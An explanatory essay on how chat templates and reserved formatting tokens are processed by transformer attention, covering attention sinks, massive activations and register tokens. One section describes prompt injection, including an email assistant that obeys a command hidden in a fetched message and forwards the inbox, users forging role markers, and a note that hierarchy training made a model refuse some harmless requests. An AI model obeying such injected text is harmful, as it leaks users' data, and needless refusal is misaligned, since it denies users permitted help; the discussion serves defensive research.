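# How special formatting tokens anchor transformer attention and shape instruction following

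## How a conversation becomes tokens and how attention reads them

Formatting tokens are entries in a language model's vocabulary that mark the structure of its input: where a message starts, where it ends, and whether it comes from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT depend on them because the underlying network, a transformer, accepts a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than a list of messages, and computes a probability for every possible next token. That sequence contains the developer's instructions, the user's question, a web page that a search tool fetched and the model's own earlier replies.

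A transformer moves information between tokens through a mechanism called attention. Researchers have found that a few tokens with little meaning of their own, especially the first token and some delimiters, receive a very large share of attention. Security researchers have found that models sometimes obey text that has no authority over them, such as a command that an attacker hid in a web page, even though the formatting tokens correctly label the page as a tool's output. Whether the two findings are connected depends on what formatting tokens do inside the model, and researchers disagree about that.

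### From messages to one sequence

A chat template is a fixed format that uses marker tokens to turn a list of messages into one token sequence. In open models it is usually a short program that ships with the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens and replaces each with a numeric id. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, works through an example using a template derived from ChatML (Chat Markup Language), an early OpenAI format. The system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions, tells the model to answer like a pirate. The user then asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting.

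The template first emits a beginning-of-sequence token. For each message, it then writes an opening marker, the role name, a line break, the text, a closing marker and another line break. In this example, it writes the pirate instruction as a "system" message and then the helicopter question as a "user" message. It ends with an opening marker, "assistant" and a line break, leaving the text of that message for the model to write. A model that has learned the format writes a reply and then a closing marker. The serving software stops generation at that marker. If the user writes again, the software appends the reply and the new question in the same format and runs the model on the longer sequence.

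Templates can also add text that neither the user nor the model wrote. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reproduces the templates of two open models, LLaDA and Dream. Dream's tokenizer inserts a default system message telling the model it is a helpful assistant. For reasoning tasks, the experimenters also placed a tag after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model had to continue a reply it had not started.

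### Reserved tokens and ordinary subwords

The ChatML opening marker is written as a short string of brackets, bars and letters, but it enters the model's input as a single reserved token. A reserved token is a vocabulary entry kept for structure, with its own id and learned input vector. Ordinary text does not normally produce such a token.

A user can type the marker's characters into the chat box. If the tokenizer treats them as plain text, it splits them into several subwords (a bracket, a bar, some fragments of letters), each with the same vector it has in any other text. If the tokenizer instead matches the string to a reserved token, the user has inserted a real marker and can close the user message and open a system message. Serving software therefore has to turn off that matching for user text or remove the strings beforehand.

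*LLMON* (2026), a proposal for a markup language that passes structured data to models, builds on the same guarantee. Once the designers declare its delimiters special tokens, each delimiter maps to a unique token, and the data between them needs no escaping (rewriting characters that would otherwise read as markup). *LLMON* also predicts that a unique token will make the special meaning easier to learn, but leaves the choice of tokens to be evaluated. The guarantee covers only token ids, so it doesn't stop a user from writing plain text that has the same effect on the model as a marker. Only experiments that hold the text fixed can separate the effect of the reserved token from that of the characters.

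In ChatML, a role marker combines an opening token that is the same for every role with an ordinary word that names the role, so only that word distinguishes a system marker from a user marker. Other designs give each role its own token. *Supernova* (2025) describes a tokenizer in which the system marker has id 8, the user marker id 9 and the assistant marker id 10. LLaDA's template puts the role name between two reserved tokens. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) stresses that different model families use entirely different token sequences for the same role. Results from one template may therefore not apply to markers in general.

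### How attention reads the sequence

The model looks up one vector for each token id. This vector, often thousands of numbers long, is the starting value of the token's residual stream. Every layer reads the stream and adds its result to it. The stream's value at a given layer is the token's hidden state. Each layer has two parts, a feed-forward network that processes each position separately and attention, which moves information between positions. A word in the helicopter question can therefore get information about the user marker before it only through attention.

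Attention runs in many parallel units called heads. Each head multiplies the hidden state of token $i$ by three learned matrices and obtains a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the second token's value vector flows to the first:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

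Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight that token $i$ places on token $j$, and $o_i$ is the head's output for token $i$, which goes through one more matrix multiplication before it reaches that token's residual stream. The exponential and the division together form the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. If a token can attend to three tokens with scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first gets about 79% of the weight and the other two share the remaining 21%. Most current models also encode position in the queries and keys, so the score depends on both the content of the two tokens and the distance between them.

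A token's influence on the output depends on both its attention weight and its value vector. Token $j$ contributes the product $a_{ij} v_j$, so if $v_j$ is close to zero, the token adds almost nothing even with 79% of the weight. Much of the argument about formatting tokens depends on the difference between weight and influence.

The sums in the formula stop at $l = i$ and $j = i$ because of the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. In training, the model predicts the next token at every position at once, and without the mask it could simply copy the answer from the following position. (LLaDA and Dream, which fill in blanks across a whole text instead of writing from left to right, do without the mask.)

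For the first token, the softmax denominator has a single term, equal to the numerator, so the token's weight on itself is exactly 1 in every head, whatever the score. Each head then outputs the token's own value vector. Later tokens cannot change the first token's hidden state. If a template starts every conversation with the same token, that state is the same every time, and all later tokens can attend to it.

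The mask also means that an opening marker can affect the words of its message, while a closing marker can affect only what follows it. The template region is the template tokens between the end of the user's message and the first token of the reply. In the pirate exchange, it consists of the closing marker, a line break, the opening marker, "assistant" and a last line break. These tokens can attend to the whole conversation, and the model computes the first token of the reply from the last of them.

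### How post-training gives the markers a meaning

Nothing so far makes a marker mean "user". A base model, one that has only learned to continue text, knows just a few special tokens according to Lambert: one for the beginning of a sequence, one for the end, and one for padding. The role markers acquire their function in post-training, when developers train the model on conversations in the template's format. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the loss covers only part of the sequence:

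$$L = -\sum_{t \in R} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

$R$ is the set of positions in the assistant's replies. Developers mask the prompt, so the model isn't trained to predict what users write. Lambert describes two common choices for conversations with several turns. Developers can train on only the final reply, or they can train on every assistant reply and mask only the user turns. Either way, the masked text stays in the context $x_{<t}$, so training can still adjust the vectors of the user and system markers, but only in ways that make the right replies more probable.

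Models learn the outward format with little training. Lambert suggests fine-tuning OLMo 2, a base model with about one billion parameters, on a small set of human-written conversations and printing samples every 50 steps. The first samples wander, echo the question and contain garbled versions of the markers. Hundreds of steps later, the model gives short answers and stops at the right token. Lambert says that modern models follow the format "with perfect consistency", which seems fair as a description of where replies begin and end. Giving each segment the authority that belongs to its role is a different ability, and the loss above has no term for authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) point out in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that tags and writing style coincide in ordinary conversation data. User text, for example, carries user tags and also reads like a user's questions.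 A model trained on such data could learn to rely on either cue.

### The instruction hierarchy

The demand that models rank instructions by source dates from *The Instruction Hierarchy*, by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024). They traced several kinds of attack to models' tendency to give a developer's system message the same priority as text from strangers. In their example, a user asks an email assistant to read the latest message. The message arrives as tool output and contains an order to forward the whole inbox to its sender, and the assistant complies. This is a prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in material the model was only supposed to process.

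Under the hierarchy, system messages rank highest, then user messages, then the model's own outputs, then tool outputs. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction that fits the higher ones, such as a user's request that a car-sales bot speak Spanish. It should ignore an instruction that does not fit, or refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed. Wallace and colleagues used synthetic conversations to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo this behaviour. When a conversation contained an injected command, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the command. Defence against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its safety training) rose by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. But the training also led the model to refuse some harmless requests. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction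 Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) credits this work as the first training-based response to the problem and extends the scheme to five levels.

Ye and colleagues distinguish two possible explanations for this better behaviour. The model may detect that the text came from a tool and discount any command in it, or it may match the command to a familiar kind of attack. The protection would carry over to new kinds of attack only in the first case.

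Current specifications keep the ranking and refine it. The Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) public document on how its models should behave, ranks root rules that nobody can override first, then system, developer and user instructions, and finally guidelines that context can override. Assistant messages, tool messages and quoted text have no authority by default. The later of two instructions of equal rank wins, so following the specification requires some sensitivity to position. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values in October 2026, announcing the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged".

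All of this assumes that the model can tell which role a piece of text has. In the 2025 specification, the application sets the role of each message, and a developer may submit "assistant" messages that the assistant never generated. A message's role therefore doesn't guarantee who wrote it, and the model has to recover the role from the token sequence.

### Looking inside, and three views of what is there

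Researchers mainly use two methods to test whether it does. One is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property, such as the role of a segment, from a token's hidden state. If the probe succeeds, the hidden state contains that information in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it.

Activation patching replaces an internal state in one run of the model with the corresponding state from a run on a different input, and measures how the output changes. A large change is evidence that the state causally affects the behaviour, and a probe cannot provide this kind of evidence.

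An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. A massive activation is a value far larger than typical that appears in a few hidden dimensions at a few tokens. A register token is a content-free token that designers add to the input so the model can use its position for internal computation.

Three views of what formatting tokens do lead to different predictions about the email assistant. If attention sinks are a by-product of the architecture, we can't infer anything about roles from heavy attention to the marker before the fetched email, since the marker might draw just as much attention if it named another speaker. If a chat model's behaviour is largely determined at the template tokens, researchers should be able to change the response by altering the hidden states at those tokens without changing the email, and we would expect the markers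 to strongly influence whose words the email counts as. Ye and colleagues argue that models infer roles mainly from style, in which case an order that sounds like the user's will count as the user's, even under a correct tool marker. The question is whom the model treats as the speaker when the marker names one source and the wording suggests another, and what part, if any, the formatting tokens play in that.

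## The view that attention sinks are a by-product of the architecture

Attention sinks show that attention doesn't always go to the tokens with the most useful content, so heavy attention to a role marker isn't good evidence that a model gets the role from it. The first token in the sequence usually receives the most attention, but its hidden state is the same whether a later command came from the user or from a fetched email. Attending to it therefore can't help the heads identify who gave the command.

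According to this view, attention sinks and the massive activations that often accompany them serve a numerical function in the network. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on models trained without role markers.

### Weights that must add up to one

Softmax gives a head no way to attend to nothing. Suppose a head has 100 keys and none is relevant, so all score 0. Each key still gets 1% of the weight, and the head adds the average of 100 irrelevant value vectors to the residual stream.

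Now let one key score 8 while the other 99 score 0. Since $e^8$ is about 2,981 and $e^0$ is 1, the weight on the high-scoring key is

$$\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8} + 99\,e^{0}} \approx \frac{2981}{3080} \approx 0.97$$

The other 99 keys share the remaining 3% of the weight. If the value vector behind the high-scoring key is close to zero, the head's output is about 3% of the average of the other value vectors, so the head does almost nothing. The head can still respond to a relevant token, because another key with a score of 12 would take about 98% of the weight and its value vector would pass through nearly intact.

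Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a real head that works this way in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the beginning-of-sequence token. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the beginning-of-sequence token the shortest, so when the previous token is not an apostrophe, the head is an approximate "no-op", meaning it changes almost nothing.

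### From a streaming problem to pretraining experiments

Barbero and colleagues trace early observations of the pattern to 2019 work on "null attention" and on similar no-ops in BERT, an early transformer. Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" in 2023 in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, the StreamingLLM paper. They were trying to make streaming inference more efficient, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts. A sliding window saves memory by letting each token attend only to recent tokens, but Xiao and colleagues found that performance dropped unless the software also kept the initial sink tokens. The example above suggests why, since removing the high-scoring key would raise the 99 irrelevant keys' share of the weight from 3% to 100%.

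*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Mingjie Sun et al., 2024) connected attention sinks to massive activations, which were thousands of times larger than other values and occurred almost exclusively at first tokens and delimiters.

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) studied when and why sinks appear. They counted a head as having a sink if the tokens in a sequence placed, on average, more than 30% of their attention on the first token. In the base version of LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads met this test on natural text and 91% did on random tokens. In the chat version, the figure for natural text was also 99%. The LLaMA2 models barely changed between base and chat, although Mistral-7B fell from 97% to 88%. Sinks therefore exist before developers introduce any chat template, and training on conversations mostly preserves them.

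To find the cause, Gu and colleagues trained small models of about 60 million parameters (not counting the vocabulary vectors) on 5 billion tokens. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step run, and about 18% of heads had one at the end. The sink's position depended on the training data. When they replaced the first two tokens of every training sequence with random ones, the sink moved to the second token. When they put one fixed token at the second or third position of every sequence, the sink moved to that position.

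Two further experiments bear directly on the softmax explanation. In the first, the team gave each head an extra learned key that belonged to no token and had a value vector fixed at zero. The sinks left the first token entirely and 73% of heads used the extra key, with no loss of accuracy. In the second, the team replaced the zero with a long fixed vector, so attending to the extra key changed a head's output, and almost all the sinks returned to the first token. So the heads needed somewhere to put attention weight with little or no effect on their output, and a real token was only one way to provide it.

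In the other experiment, the team replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which scores each key separately, so the weights no longer have to add up to one. Only 0.4% of heads then had sinks, and the loss was slightly lower than with softmax. When the team kept the sigmoid but divided the weights by their total, the share of heads with sinks rose to 30%. This comparison is especially informative because the two sigmoid versions differ only in normalisation. In models with one billion parameters, unnormalised sigmoid attention cut sinks from 45% of heads to 2.5%, though the loss was slightly higher (3.10 against 3.07).

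### How the first token becomes a sink

The softmax constraint explains why a sink is useful, but a network still has to construct a key that scores highly against almost any query. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) worked out how Llama and Qwen models do this.

The process starts with a massive activation. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward network in the second of 32 layers writes it. For a few coordinates $k$ of the hidden state, that network's output is approximately

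$$F_k(\tilde h) \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2$$

where $\tilde h$ is the token's normalised hidden state, $s$ is a fixed direction and $\lambda_k$ is a very large number. For most tokens $\tilde h$ has almost no component along $s$, so nothing unusual happens. For a token that does point along $s$, the square and the large factor produce an enormous value. The affected coordinates share nearly the same $s$, which is why they jump together and in fixed proportions.

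The first token points along $s$ because it attends only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear transformation to it in every prompt, and the learned weights turn the result towards $s$. Sun and colleagues tried every vocabulary entry in the first position. In Llama 2 7B, 99.65% produced a massive activation, and the lowest figure for any model was 98.4%. The same entries rarely produced one later in the sequence. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose vectors had hardly changed during training. Some delimiters follow a similar path at later positions because they attend mainly to themselves in early heads.

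Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the extreme values persist until a later layer cancels them. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward network of the second-to-last layer does this by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction.

Normalisation turns the massive activation into a usable key. Most current models have a pre-norm design, which means that they rescale the hidden state $h$ before each attention or feed-forward step. The usual operation, RMSNorm, gives every hidden state the same length:

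$$\tilde h = \sqrt{d}\;\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

with $d$ the number of coordinates. Take a hidden state of 4,096 numbers in which one is 2,000, one is −1,000 and the rest are around 1. Its length is about 2,237, so RMSNorm multiplies everything by 64/2,237, or roughly 0.029. The two large values become 57 and −29, while each of the others shrinks to about 0.03. Almost everything specific to the token has gone from what the next step receives. In Llama 2 7B, tokens with massive activations differed before the spike, but pointed in nearly the same direction after it.

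A head computes a key by multiplying this normalised state by a learned matrix. Because the state is almost constant, the key is too, and it depends on only a few rows of the matrix. In some heads, ordinary queries lie closer to this constant key than to the keys of ordinary tokens, and those heads have sinks. Gu and colleagues had measured the same geometry in LLaMA3-8B, where the first token's key is unusually short but points in a direction so close to that of the queries that it still scores higher than the other keys. The first token's value vector is also short, so attending to it adds little to the head's output.

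If a role marker acquired a massive activation through this mechanism, the middle layers would receive nearly the same vector from it whichever role it marked. The marker would then be a poor place to store the speaker's identity, at least until a late layer cancelled the activation.

### A different circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 forms a sink in another way. It adds a learned position vector to each token's vector, and each head adds a constant vector, the query bias $b$, to every query. The score between tokens $i$ and $j$ therefore contains the term $b \cdot k_j$, which is the same for every attending token $i$. If this term is large for one position, the whole sequence attends to that position.

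Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, showed that the query bias adds a very large amount to the first position's attention score. The first layer's feed-forward network turns the first position vector into extreme values on a few coordinates, and the key matrices turn those coordinates into keys that line up with the query bias. They tested this account by disabling parts of the smallest GPT-2 model while it processed 300 passages of prose, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long. In the intact model, tokens in the second half of a passage placed 56.3% of their attention on the first position, averaged over layers 4 to 11.

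Deleting the first token's own vector left that figure at 56.1%, while replacing the first position vector with the second reduced it to 1.7%. The sink thus depends on the token's position and hardly at all on its identity. Removing the query bias reduced the figure to 25.1%. Zeroing the three parts of the key matrices that read the extreme coordinates lowered it to 36.7%, while zeroing three random parts changed nothing.

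Many later models have sinks even though they have no query bias or learned position vectors. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures build sinks through different circuits. This limits how far one can generalise from the Llama mechanism. It also suggests that sinks form because of something the architectures have in common, since training produces them through more than one circuit.

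### What the network gains from a sink

A head that can switch itself off is useful, but Barbero and colleagues propose a broader benefit. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens. In a deep network, repeated mixing can make the tokens' hidden states so similar that the differences between them disappear. Sinks slow this down, because weight on a nearly empty value vector moves no information. The team expressed the idea as a bound on how much a small change to token $i$'s input can alter the state of token $j$ after $L$ layers:

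$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \;\le\; C^{L} \sum_{i \to k_1 \to \cdots \to j} \bar a^{(L)}_{j k_{L-1}} \cdots\, \bar a^{(1)}_{k_1 i}$$

The sum runs over all routes information can take from $i$ to $j$, one step per layer. Each $\bar a$ is the attention weight for that step, summed over heads, plus a term for a token's direct path to its own next state. $C$ bounds how much a layer can magnify a change. If a sink receives 97% of the weight in a head, the weights for steps between ordinary tokens become small, and their product over many layers becomes even smaller.

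As a test, the team changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the network. The disturbance stayed fairly contained with the beginning-of-sequence token in place, but spread much further without it. A weakness of this comparison is that removing the token may badly impair Gemma in general, and the extra spreading could be one of many effects. In the team's own 120-million-parameter models, trained with this token always first, removing it reduced sinks from 91% of heads to almost none, but also raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

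The over-mixing account also predicts that larger models, and models trained on longer texts, should have more sinks. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, with a stricter threshold of 80% of attention, the share of heads with a sink was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. Barbero and colleagues also trained 120-million-parameter models on sequences of different lengths, using 5 billion tokens in total for each model. Sinks were almost absent at a length of 128 tokens and much more common at greater lengths.

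The results on length fit poorly with those of Sun and colleagues, who trained models of 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Their models had sinks in 42% of heads when the maximum length was 256 tokens and in 46% when it was 4,096. When the team kept the long sequences but left the first 1,024 positions out of the loss, the share fell to 13%. Leaving out the first 2,048 reduced it to 1.2%. If sinks were mainly a defence against mixing in long texts, training on long contexts alone should have preserved them. Sun and colleagues infer that sinks let some heads attend mostly to nearby words when distant text doesn't help. The two teams used models of very different size and changed length in different ways, which may explain part of the conflict. For now, the evidence that sinks reduce mixing is better than the evidence that long contexts produce them.

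A further experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that sinks act as an off switch that responds to context. They added a gate to each head, a learned factor that scales the head's output based on the current token's hidden state. The share of heads with sinks dropped from 46% to 6%, and perplexity (a measure of prediction error) stayed at 10.1. A gate that depended only on the token's position left 41% of heads with sinks, and one that depended only on the token's initial vector left 31%.

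That finding qualifies the claim that sinks have nothing to do with roles. The first token cannot contain information about the speaker, but how much a head attends to it depends on the query, which can reflect the role of the surrounding text. A head could attend mostly to the sink throughout the user's message and become active inside a tool's output. The sink would then be involved in role-dependent behaviour, although the information about the role would come from elsewhere.

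*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* also mentions a competing interpretation, in which the model uses a sink to store information for later use. The first token cannot store information about the conversation because the causal mask prevents it from attending to later tokens, but a delimiter in the middle of a conversation could, since it can attend to everything before it.

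### Whether massive activations cause sinks

In the Llama mechanism, a massive activation leads to a constant key, which leads to a sink, so the massive activation appears to be the cause. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) supports this with an intervention on LLaMA3 8B. Removing what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to the beginning-of-sequence token prevented the massive activation from forming, and no layer developed a sink.

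Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, object that such edits change a hidden state's direction as well as its size, so they cannot isolate the effect of size. The edits also break a trained model whose later heads have adapted to one particular key. A model that never had massive activations might still have learned to make sinks.

Sun and colleagues tested that possibility by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different kinds of normalisation:

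| Normalisation | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Same, but normalising only queries and keys on the input side | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh, which limits each coordinate separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The three alternatives reduced the largest activation by a factor of at least seven without hurting prediction, but none of them removed the sinks. The DynamicTanh model had the most sinks, even though a spike was least useful there, because a function that treats each coordinate separately cannot use one large value to shrink all the others. Turning off weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, raised the largest activation above 12,000 but lowered the share of heads with sinks to 34%. The version of the paper for the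 ICML 2026 conference, *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*, identifies pre-norm as the design choice that lets massive activations and sinks occur together.

The results of the LLaMA3 ablation and these training runs are compatible. In a trained pre-norm model, massive activations help produce the sink, so removing them can destroy the sink, but transformers in general don't need them to have sinks.

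Chen and Yao go further and reverse the direction of cause. They look at the gradients, the signals that tell each part of a network how to change during training. For the value vector $v_s$ of a sink token, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_{v_s} L = \sum_t a_{ts}\, g_t$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient arriving at the head's output for token $t$ and $a_{ts}$ is the attention that token $t$ places on the sink. When most later tokens attend heavily to the first token, gradients from the whole sequence pile up there. RMSNorm weakens the gradient that passes back through it roughly in proportion to the size of the activation. A massive activation would therefore protect the first token from this pressure, and training would produce it in response to the sink.

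They tested this with a modification called V-scale, which multiplies each value vector by $r/(r+C)$, where $r$ is its squared length and $C$ is a learned constant. This hardly changes long value vectors, but it shrinks short ones, such as the sink's, even further and greatly reduces the gradient that flows back through them. In models of 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters, V-scale preserved the sinks and clearly reduced the activations at the first token. The gradient account predicts this result, but V-scale also changes the forward computation. Making the sink's value vector even shorter may remove another reason for a massive activation.

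A second ICML 2026 paper, *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, makes that alternative more plausible. In its account, sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, and massive activations complement them by limiting mixing between the sink token and the rest. In its intervention experiments, removing the sink token's value vector restored sinks even with massive activations fully suppressed. This suggests another interpretation of the LLaMA3 ablation. Without a massive activation, the first token's value vector may no longer be negligible, so every head that uses that token as a sink would add unwanted content to the other tokens, and this disruption could prevent sinks from forming.

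The order in which the sink and the extreme activation appear across layers offers independent evidence. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026) defines the start of a sink as the first layer in which at least half the heads place more than 30% of their attention on the first position, averaged over later tokens. In Qwen3, 10 prompts reached that point at layer 3 and 40 prompts at layer 7. The extreme activation appeared at layer 6 in both groups for every threshold between 2,000 and 20,000. An activation of that size therefore came too late to cause the sink in the 10 early prompts, although smaller changes in the same coordinates might have contributed.

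Yang and Song looked for a broader precursor of sinks in the singular values of the hidden states, which describe how the variation among tokens is spread over different directions. They compared prompts at the same layer of the same model, before any sink had formed. Adding the singular values to measurements of current attention raised the average precision of predicting a sink in the next layer from 0.857 to 0.913. For individual prompts, the signal was clearest two to three layers before the sink formed. They then changed only the singular values, after a layer had finished computing its attention, and measured sinks in later layers. Changing them in the learned direction weakened sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but strengthened them in GPT-OSS. The effects were small (0.01 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1) but larger than those of most random changes of the same size. The state of all the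 tokens together therefore influences whether a sink forms.

I think pre-norm transformers usually form sinks through massive activations, but that the argument for massive activations as the general cause has failed. Chen and Yao offer a plausible explanation of why training produces these activations, though so far only in small models. None of the proposed causal orders involves a message's role, such as system or user.

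### First-token attraction without softmax

All the transformer evidence points to softmax as at least part of the explanation. Mamba is a test of whether it can be the whole explanation, because it has no softmax attention. It belongs to the state-space models, which read a sequence from left to right and update a memory of fixed size. Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, start from the fact that the output of its central layer can be written in a form that resembles attention:

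$$y_l = \sum_{j \le l} A_{lj}\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the input for token $j$, and $A_{lj}$ determines how much that token contributes to the output for token $l$. These coefficients can be negative and do not have to add up to one. They also contain a factor that shrinks a token's contribution as more tokens follow it. If softmax alone caused attention sinks, nothing in this formula should favour the first token.

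Yet the team found a strong concentration on the first token in Falcon-Mamba-7B. They sampled 200 of the 4,096 channels in each layer, treated each channel like an attention head and applied a version of the 30% test. The first token's score rose with depth and was higher on average than that of any other position. In the last layers, nearly all tokens drew mainly on the first token.

Nguyen and colleagues explain this through the order of processing. The first token receives nothing from other tokens, while every later token receives something from it. They modelled the layers as continuous time and proved that, from almost every starting point, the later tokens converge exponentially on the direction of the first token or its exact opposite. The proof needs strong simplifications, such as that the channels share certain parameters and that those parameters stay constant across layers or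 settle to fixed values. Simulations with random parameters showed similar clustering when these conditions did not fully hold.

The Mamba result is probably not the same phenomenon as a transformer sink. The theorem describes tokens that become more alike because the first one attracts them, whereas Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks keep tokens distinct. A large coefficient in Mamba's reconstructed attention also doesn't establish that the channel is idle, since the first token may be contributing a lot. In transformers of up to one billion parameters, removing softmax's sum-to-one constraint removed the sinks, so softmax remains the best explanation for why transformer heads need a place to put unused weight. The Mamba result suggests that reading from left to right can favour the first token even without that need, which is a second architectural reason not to treat heavy attention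 to an opening token as evidence of the token's meaning.

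## Register tokens and built-in sinks

If attention heads must put surplus weight somewhere, a designer can provide a place for it and then check what happens to the tokens that used to receive it. Researchers have tried this with extra tokens, an extra term in the softmax, and gates. The effect is easiest to see in image models, where attention maps show which tokens received the surplus weight before.

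### Registers in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares, called patches, and treats each one as a token. It usually adds a class token, whose final state summarizes the image. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) examined DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. About 2.4% of its patch tokens ended up with a norm (vector length) above 150, while most stayed below 100. These outliers received so much attention that maps of the model's attention showed bright spots in the background instead of outlining the objects.

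The outliers appeared mostly on patches that closely resembled their neighbours. They emerged around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of the training run and only in the three largest of six model sizes. A linear classifier could recover a patch's position from an ordinary token 41.7% of the time, but from an outlier only 22.8%. However, a classifier identified aircraft types correctly 79.1% of the time from a single outlier, but only 17.1% from a single ordinary patch token. The outliers had lost much of the information about their own patch and gained information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models reuse redundant patches as storage space.

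To fix this, they appended a few learned tokens with no image content, called registers, and discarded them at the end. They retrained three kinds of model with four registers each, which added less than 2% to the computation. High norms now occurred only in the registers, not in the patches, and the attention maps became smooth. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard classification benchmark, rose from 84.3% to 84.8%, and its score for locating objects without supervision rose from 35.3 to 55.4 on one dataset. OpenCLIP, which learns from captioned images, also lost its outliers, but its object-location score fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1.

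The stored information moved to the registers along with the norms. In a model with one register, a classifier identified aircraft from the register with 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% it reached from outlier patches in a model without registers.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) showed in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* that retraining is unnecessary. They traced the outliers to a few neurons in the feed-forward networks (ten in OpenCLIP). They then added one blank token to a trained model, copied each neuron's highest activation to that token and set the neuron to zero at every other token. The outliers moved to the new token. DINOv2 kept its ImageNet accuracy, and its object-location score rose from 32.2 to 53.8, compared with 56.2 for a version trained with registers. Starting the new token as zeros, random numbers or the average patch made almost no difference.

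When Jiang and colleagues silenced the neurons without providing a substitute for the outliers, OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy dropped from 71.3% to 55.6%. They then gave each head one fixed extra key and one fixed value vector, averaged from the register over 1,000 images, and accuracy returned to 71.3%. Because these vectors are the same for every image, they can't hold information about a particular one. Registers do contain such information, but OpenCLIP didn't need it from them for this task.

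The other experiment used photographs with a misleading word written on the object, which can make the related model CLIP name the word instead of the object. Moving the outliers onto the patches with the writing cut the attack's success rate from 50.5% to 7.5%. A token that acts as a register can therefore lose its own content, which would be a serious problem for a token meant to mark who is speaking.

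### A softmax term that belongs to no token

The counterpart of the fixed key and value in a language model is a key-value pair that each head learns during pretraining. In Gu and colleagues' small models, such a pair drew the attention sinks away from the first token even when the pair's value vector was fixed at zero.

A simpler version drops the extra key as well and keeps only one number $s$ per head. Writing $z_{ij}$ for the score between tokens $i$ and $j$, the attention weight becomes

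$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{e^{s} + \sum_{l \le i} e^{z_{il}}}$$

The term $e^s$ takes a share of the total but has no value vector, so that share contributes nothing to the head's output. The weights on real tokens now add up to less than one:

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} = \frac{Z_i}{e^{s} + Z_i} = \sigma(\log Z_i - s), \qquad Z_i = \sum_{l \le i} e^{z_{il}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The head's output is the ordinary softmax output multiplied by this factor. In the earlier example of a head with 100 irrelevant keys that all score 0, setting $s$ to 8 makes the weights sum to about 3%, so the head's output is close to zero without any token serving as a sink. If one key scores 12 instead, it receives a weight of about 98% and its value vector passes through almost unchanged.

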